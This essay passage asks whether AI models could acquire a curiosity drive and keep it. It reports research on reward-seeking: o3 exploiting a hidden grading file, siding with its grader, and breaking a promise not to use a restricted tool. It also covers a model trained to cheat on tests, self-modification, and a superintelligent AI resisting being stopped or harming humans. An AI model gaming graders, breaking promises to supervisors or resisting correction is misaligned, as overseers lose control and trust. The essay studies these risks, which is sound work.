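Language models look for information when it helps them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a case from the training of OpenAI's model o3. One version of the model added irrelevant code to its answer because a hidden grading file in its workspace checked for that code. Knowing what was in the file could raise the model's score, so its use of the file was instrumental and is not evidence for or against curiosity.

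An experimenter could test a language model for curiosity by adapting the payment test used on small networks. The model would complete a coding task and submit an answer it cannot change. It could then open a file that reveals whether the answer was right. The experimenter would tell the model that the user will get the result anyway, and would delete the session afterwards, so the model could not use the result or pass it on.

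It is hard to find something the model would be reluctant to give up in exchange for information. Losing points in a prompt doesn't matter to a deployed model unless it cares about points. One possibility is a small budget of file openings that the user has asked the model to save for another job. The experimenter would first check that the model uses openings on useful files and refuses to use them on empty ones. If it also refuses to reopen a file it has just read, but uses an opening to see the useless result, it is probably seeking new information and not just opening files out of habit.

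That would still leave the origin of the drive unknown. An experimenter could investigate it by training four copies of one pretrained model. Two would read documents about a character who loves to learn, while the other two would read documents of equal length about, say, punctuality. One copy from each pair would then do reinforcement learning on tasks where opening extra files improves the answer. The other would do tasks that contain everything it needs. The results might look like these invented figures, which give the share of useless files that each copy pays to open:

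| | Exploring did not help in training | Exploring helped in training |
|---|---|---|
| Documents about punctuality | 10% | 25% |
| Documents about love of learning | 30% | 60% |

The 10% would be the level with neither teaching nor reward, and might come from imitating people. Teaching alone adds 20 percentage points and reward alone adds 15. Together they add 50, which is 15 more than the sum of their separate effects. The 15 points from reward alone would be the clearest evidence for the narrow conclusion that models come to want information for its own sake. Even then, the experimenter would have to rule out habit by making the model find the file in an unfamiliar way.

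Reading the model's stated reasons would not be an adequate shortcut. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A simpler first step might be to use an existing kind of training task. Kutasov and colleagues included tools that were never useful for the task in some of their training conversations. Researchers could count how often a model tries such tools anyway, and whether it tries them less when each attempt is penalized.

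### Siding with the grader

The goal misgeneralisation experiments of 2022 give more direct evidence on whether training for results gives models unintended goals. Researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right end of a game level, and it learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. This showed that good results in training can hide the wrong goal, but running to the right may have been only a habit.

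A language model can pursue something more abstract, such as whatever its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's answers. A model is "reward-seeking" if it shapes its behaviour around what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model behaves just like an obedient one as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the shorter account of research by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), explains how they told the two kinds of model apart.

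They gave models false beliefs by training them on invented articles and textbooks. One copy of a model learned that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in the programming language Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. Another copy learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies the same coding tasks and calculated

grader gap = share of comprehensions when the grader likes them − share when the leadership does.

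If the shares were 70% and 40%, for example, the gap would be 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A single false belief would have been harder to interpret, because a model that started writing comprehensions might have inferred that users like them too, or might have written them just because the documents mentioned them. Here the documents for both copies describe both styles, and the model has to choose between following the grader and following the users.

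The researchers put the claims in documents because a model might not believe them in a prompt, or might recognise a test. Some models did treat the contrast as a test, and one reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that.

They applied the method to versions of o3 saved at different points in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during the run. When the documents set other authorities against each other, such as users against OpenAI's leadership, the gaps stayed comparatively flat, so the model was not simply becoming more responsive to any authority it had read about.

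The effect also appeared in a test of honesty, in which the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it needed the tool to complete the task. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time if it had learned from documents that the grader rewards completing tasks, and 24% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the difference rose from 16 to 78 percentage points. Højmark and colleagues note that both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking in the early version, perhaps because reading so much about honesty made it more salient.

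They also checked the method on models whose leanings they knew. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy had learned to please. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained another copy to cheat on tests for reward. That copy's grader gap was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

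The o3 result is hard to explain as imitation alone. The model may well have read about AIs that try to please their graders, but the effect grew during the run, after pretraining had ended. It isn't a simple habit either, since the model's choices changed with its beliefs. But the result doesn't show that the model has a terminal drive. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding changes to its parameters.

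It might also help to teach one copy of the model that the grader's scores affect future training, and another that nobody uses them any more. A model that seeks approval only to protect another goal should stop seeking scores that nobody uses, whereas one that values approval for itself should not. Models that suspect they are being tested would be a problem here too.

The effect may also not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, reports a failed attempt to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. This shows that reinforcement learning on checkable answers does not always make a model measurably more reward-seeking. It does not refute the o3 result, because the two training runs presumably differed in many ways.

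Even if some models did want a grader's approval for its own sake, that desire would be a poor analogue of curiosity. Animals came to want things that helped them reproduce, and hardly any came to want genetic success itself. A grader's approval is very close to what training selects for, so a model that wanted it would resemble a person who wanted to spread their genes. Pope's argument about missing concepts allows for this difference. The o3 result is therefore better evidence that training can produce unintended goals than that it turns useful means into ends.

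### One strategy for many environments

Reward-seeking has an advantage over cleverer tricks because it works wherever there is a grader. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at several organisations, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

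A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a model can use either a trick that works in only one environment or a general strategy of finding out what the grader rewards. The model uses each in proportion to its weight. The trick's weight starts at 1,000 times the general strategy's. Each training step multiplies the trick's weight by 1.02 and the general strategy's by 1.01. After 1,000 steps in one environment, the trick's lead has grown.

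If the same 1,000 steps are split evenly among ten environments, each with its own trick, each trick gets 100 steps and grows by a factor of 1.02¹⁰⁰ ≈ 7.2. The general strategy benefits from all 1,000 steps and grows by a factor of 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 21,000. It finishes with almost three times the weight of any trick, although it started far behind and gained less from each step.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with its own toy model. In that model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, but the rarer it is, the more varied the training has to be. This is a hypothesis about real training. The o3 experiments did not test it, because they compared stages of one run rather than runs with different amounts of variety.

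Natural selection may favour general drives for a similar reason. If a species lives in forests for a thousand generations and then in grassland, a taste for one forest fruit helps only in the forest, while an interest in anything new may help in both places. Sorg and colleagues found something comparable in simulations, where a reward that suited one environment worked almost as well in another that exposed the same weakness in the agent.

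The comparison depends on what the environments have in common. Suppose that, in the calculation, looking for information helps in only three of the ten environments. It then benefits from 300 steps and grows by a factor of about 20 (1.01³⁰⁰). If it began as rare as the reward-seeking strategy, it would remain far behind the tricks, even in the three environments where it helps. Real training for AI agents may favour exploration more, since reading files and searching probably help with most long tasks. But every reinforcement learning environment has a reward, while only some contain anything worth finding out. Variety alone should therefore favour an interest in the grader at least as much as an interest in information.

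A general tendency to look things up would not show what motivates a model. The tendency could come from a drive, from correctly calculating that the information is useful, or from a conscientious character learned from text. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should also take seriously several related motives, which carry different risks.

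There is also evidence that training often fails to produce general dispositions of any kind. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. For example, Kutasov and colleagues report that nearly all of the Claude 4 models' harmlessness training took place in ordinary conversations without tools. This training had been enough for models that mostly chatted, but it did not carry over well to models that acted on their own.

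This suggests that a model rewarded for looking things up may not become curious in general. It doesn't contradict the prediction about varied training, though, because the training that generalised poorly was not very varied. When Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to some of the conversations, the models improved slightly faster on the dilemmas, even though the users' requests were the same and the tools were of no use. A corresponding experiment on curiosity would hold the total amount of training fixed, vary the number of settings in which looking helps, and offer each model useless information in a setting it had never seen.

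## Whether an acquired drive for information would last

A model that acquired a curiosity drive might not keep it. Developers usually keep training their models, and later training could remove the drive if it began to lower the model's score. A much more capable AI might also be able to rewrite itself and might choose to remove the drive. Musk's hope that a curious AI would protect people depends on the drive surviving both.

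### Training a drive away

In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, a drive of strength y only causes mistakes once the agent has learned to rate looks correctly. The agent then accepts looks whose true benefit is anywhere between −y and 0. Suppose the looks on offer have benefits spread evenly from −1 to 1. The agent then makes a mistake on a share y/2 of occasions and loses y/2 each time on average, so the drive costs

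y/2 × y/2 = y²/4

per occasion. A drive of 0.1 costs 0.0025, and one of 0.05 costs a quarter as much. Gradient descent follows the slope of this cost, which is y/2, so the pressure on the drive weakens as the drive does. With a step size of 0.01, the drive would halve about every 138 steps and never quite reach zero.

The replicator equation gives the speed at which selection replaces one type of animal with another. If x is a type's share of the population, f its fitness and f̄ the average fitness, then

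d(ln x)/dt = f − f̄.

If curious animals are 0.25% less fit than incurious ones, their share takes about 3,700 generations to fall from 99% to 1%, or about 74,000 years at 20 years per generation. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that human curiosity has had no time to adjust to modern science.

The same equation describes some kinds of machine learning. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) traces the equation's spread from population biology to trial-and-error learning. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a biologist reads it as differential reproduction, while a reinforcement learning researcher reads it as a policy update with vanishingly small steps. A learner that followed the equation would also need about 3,700 rounds to overcome the same disadvantage, but a round can take seconds instead of decades,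 and developers can make the steps larger.

Real training can take effect very quickly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* tracks 15 patterns of activity inside a small language model during 20 updates on mathematics problems. Patterns that went with correct answers at the start generally grew stronger, those that went with wrong answers generally weakened, and both changes levelled off after three to five updates. Selection can also be quick when it is strong enough. From 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations they also had spotted coats and floppy ears.

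Training also gives many chances to penalise a rare mistake. The company Reflection reports in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that its model made over 100 million attempts at tasks in four weeks of reinforcement learning. If the model looked at useless information in one attempt in a thousand, it would have done so more than 100,000 times.

A drive that doesn't reduce reward would escape this pressure. In the mathematics experiment, the patterns unrelated to correct answers stayed near their original levels overall, though 20 updates is a short test. If developers penalise long responses, however, looking for information would in effect lower the model's reward each time.

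A large penalty could protect the drive. Suppose a model places a value of 1 on any look, and training deducts 2 for each useless one. If the model knows the penalty, it declines every useless look, so training has nothing to penalise. The drive survives at full strength and reappears wherever the penalty for looking is less than 1. Varying the penalty would work better, because the model would take useless looks when the penalty was small, and training could then weaken the drive.

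### Do early traits survive?

Research on language models suggests that early traits can last, but none of it concerns curiosity. Kutasov and colleagues taught Claude good behaviour that survived later reinforcement learning, but that training was aimed at harmlessness and so was unlikely to remove it. Geodesic, an AI safety research group, uses a toy model to illustrate "rich-get-richer dynamics", in which a model's dispositions before heavy reinforcement learning affect the ones it has afterwards.

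Later training can also change a model's dispositions a great deal, as it did when o3 came to side more with its grader. Another experiment in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* suggests when a learned means persists. A small model answered arithmetic questions with four options, each accompanied by a hint from the user, and earned reward only for correct answers. After 100 updates, or 12,800 responses, models whose training hints were right at least half the time followed almost every hint in a test where all the hints were wrong. Models whose training hints were right 10% or 25% of the time, which is no better than guessing, did not come to follow them.

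The models had learned to rely on hints because hints helped, and they kept relying on them where hints did harm. But their parameters were fixed during the test, so training could not correct the habit. Retraining the models on bad hints would show how fast such a habit disappears. To test curiosity the same way, researchers could reward exploration until a model passes the payment test, then penalize useless looks and repeat the test at intervals.

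### The titanium-cube maker

Yudkowsky and Soares think that a capable AI might remove its own curiosity drive. Today's models can't do this because they don't understand their own parameters, but *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, another supplement to their book, predicts that future AIs will be able to change themselves freely. An AI that could calculate the value of information might then see its curiosity as a crude substitute for that calculation and replace it. It would have reason to do so even if it didn't value efficiency for its own sake, because its resources are limited and pointless puzzles would take time away from its other aims.

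*Curiosity Isn't Convergent* also argues that an AI without curiosity would not adopt it. Its example is an AI that wants only to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. Someone suggests that the AI rebuild itself to pursue happiness. The AI correctly predicts that it would enjoy the result and never want to change back, but also that its future self would spend resources on happiness that could have gone into cubes. It refuses because it judges the proposal by the number of cubes.

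To make the refusal seem less strange, they reverse the offer and imagine an alien with a pill that would make you care about titanium cubes above everything else. After taking it, you would not ask anyone for a cure, since a cure would mean fewer cubes, but that gives you no reason to take the pill now. They use the same reasoning when they compare a love of discovery to a drug that makes people enjoy opening car doors.

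But this reasoning should also stop a truly curious agent from giving up its curiosity. Let K be the knowledge that a plan yields, y the value the agent places on each unit of knowledge for its own sake, and V the value of everything else the plan achieves. The agent chooses the plan with the highest

V + yK.

Suppose one plan gives 90 cubes and 20 discoveries, while another gives 100 cubes and 8 discoveries. An agent that values a discovery as much as a cube scores the plans at 110 and 108 and chooses the first. If it deleted its curiosity, it would then choose the second. The agent can already choose that plan and prefers not to, so by its current values, deleting the drive looks like a loss of 2. The same holds for any numbers, as long as the deletion brings no separate benefit, such as freeing computing power or satisfying someone who demands it.

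A curious agent could still become more efficient. Instead of investigating things on impulse, it might calculate which investigations would teach it the most, much as someone who loves reading may use a library catalogue instead of wandering along the shelves. This changes how the agent looks for knowledge but not its desire for knowledge, because efficiency is a good reason to give up the impulse but no reason to stop valuing what the agent learns.

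### Drives an agent would rather not have

The result reverses if the agent's curiosity influences its everyday choices but not its decisions about changing itself. Such an agent might follow the plan with 90 cubes, judge that plan by cubes alone, and conclude that removing the drive would gain it 10 cubes. Its curiosity is still a terminal drive even though the agent doesn't approve of it.

Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction therefore fits drives that an agent does not endorse, as their own wording allows. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder* describes an AI that has a curiosity impulse but lacks the emotional make-up to be fond of it. It calls a goal such as baking 300-metre cheesecakes "self-endorsing", because an AI with that goal sees that keeping it leads to more giant cheesecakes. A footnote to *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent* exempts AIs that would prefer to pursue information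 in an emotional way. It remains an open question whether training would produce drives that the AI endorses.

People want to keep some of their drives and weaken others. Many try to control their tempers or, like the people in Byrnes's story of Ev, take drugs to reduce hunger, but they rarely try to get rid of their curiosity. *Elon Musk says his religion is 'one of curiosity'* (Mollman, 2024) reports on an interview in which Musk spoke of curiosity almost as a faith. People make these judgements without regard to what evolution selected for. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that people would rather love a few children than spend all their time at sperm or egg donor clinics, and that natural selection also failed to make them wish they preferred the clinics.

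Human curiosity shows that an evolved drive can survive reflection, but it's limited evidence that such a drive would survive self-modification. Nobody can yet delete their curiosity, so we don't know how many people would keep all of it if they could. Some might keep their interest in science and drop the urge to check their phones.

People can also come to approve of a drive after they acquire it. Yudkowsky and Soares describe someone who takes the same route to a grocery shop a hundred times and misses that route after moving to another city. People learn to approve of curiosity partly from a culture that praises it. A simulated bird rewarded for novelty has no such culture. A small network trained only on results might acquire a drive without any standard for judging it.

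A language model could learn from human writing or from its developers to approve of curiosity as well as to be curious. The curiosity most likely to survive a model's reflection may therefore be the kind it copied or was taught by developers, and that kind gives the least support to the argument from evolution. A drive that arose only because seeking information raised the model's training score may be less likely to survive, because the model would have less reason to approve of it.

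Such approval could be fragile, though. Yudkowsky and Soares expect small differences in an AI's early thoughts about itself to have large effects on what it ends up wanting. They know people who trace their adult philosophy to a single thought at about the age of six and doubt they would have had it on another day.

### Would a curious AI keep people?

Musk explained his hope further in his 2026 interview with Patel. He argued that an AI that wants to understand the universe has to be curious and continue to exist, and that it will want to find out, among other things, what becomes of humanity. He called this a matter of probability and did not expect people to remain in control of an AI far more intelligent than they are.

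Patel replied that people are also trying to understand the universe, yet they aren't spreading chimpanzees across it. Musk answered that people could exterminate chimpanzees but have set up protected areas for them. This is a fair answer about survival, but people protect chimpanzees partly because they care about them, so the example doesn't show what curiosity alone would do.

The main objection, which Soares gives in a footnote to *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, is that keeping people around is not the most efficient way to satisfy a curiosity drive. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* illustrates this with an AI that loves symmetry. Human bodies are fairly symmetrical, and people make many car wheels, but the AI could rearrange the same atoms into far more symmetrical things. Similarly, *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*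 argues that a superintelligence could build minds more interesting than ours.

The blogger Scott Alexander raised further problems in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). Scientists' curiosity about fruit flies seldom benefits the flies. An AI might dissect a few thousand people, learn the basic principles and then study simulations instead. It might also lose interest. Scientists have occasionally built colonies of very contented rats, but once they knew the result, they went back to other experiments, including some that drowned rats.

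Musk's strongest answer concerns how little an AI would gain by getting rid of people. It would get a few more robots or solar cells, much like those it already had, and would lose the chance to see how humanity develops. In terms of information, a purely curious AI should keep people alive if

information from living people − information from records of them > information from other uses of the same resources.

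The right side could be very small for an AI that can use the rest of the solar system, since the Earth makes up only about three millionths of the solar system's mass. The left side could be substantial, because nobody can rerun human history and an AI can't be sure which questions it will later want to ask. This answers part of Soares's objection. Having better uses for our atoms explains why an AI wouldn't create billions of people, but it might still keep those who already exist, just as a collector who wouldn't pay to have a second-rate painting made may keep one that takes up hardly any room.

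However, the left side may not stay large, because better records and simulations would reduce it, as would each century of study. An AI that cared only about information would then act for even a tiny gain in it. It might also need the Earth's resources early on, before it could easily reach others. Musk's answer gives such an AI a reason to wait, perhaps for a very long time, but no permanent reason to spare anyone.

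A drive for information also doesn't give the AI a reason to treat people well. Alexander suggests that the AI might make half of humanity flourish and the other half suffer as a control group. Yudkowsky and Soares point to factory farms, where owners who wanted eggs kept chickens alive in miserable conditions because that was the cheapest way to get them. Pressure to treat the chickens better came from people who cared about chickens. An AI could have other values that led it to treat people well, but then the protection would come from those values rather than from the drive for information.

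The outcome also depends on what sort of curiosity the AI has. Developers might reward it for exploring lost Mayan cities and sending probes to Neptune's moons. Alexander notes that an AI that wanted to know the position of every atom in the solar system would also do these things, and that it could be certain of those positions if it emptied the solar system. If the AI valued complexity as information theory defines it, it might prefer random noise to people. The agents that ignored their mazes to watch a noisy television already had a simple version of this preference.

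xAI has had trouble with more modest aims. In 2025 its model Grok, instructed not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported, called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Yudkowsky and Soares cite this in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* as evidence that nobody can give an AI exactly the desires they intend. It is better evidence about written instructions than about drives that training instils, though choosing the right reward for curiosity looks no easier.

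Alexander, who likes the idea of a curious AI, would first build one that follows orders. Its developers could then order it to be curious and stop it if it began to harm people. An AI that valued curiosity above all else would have reason to resist being stopped, just as the cube-maker refuses to pursue happiness. The more firmly an AI endorsed its curiosity, the longer the drive would probably last, and the harder it would be to correct if developers had instilled the wrong kind.
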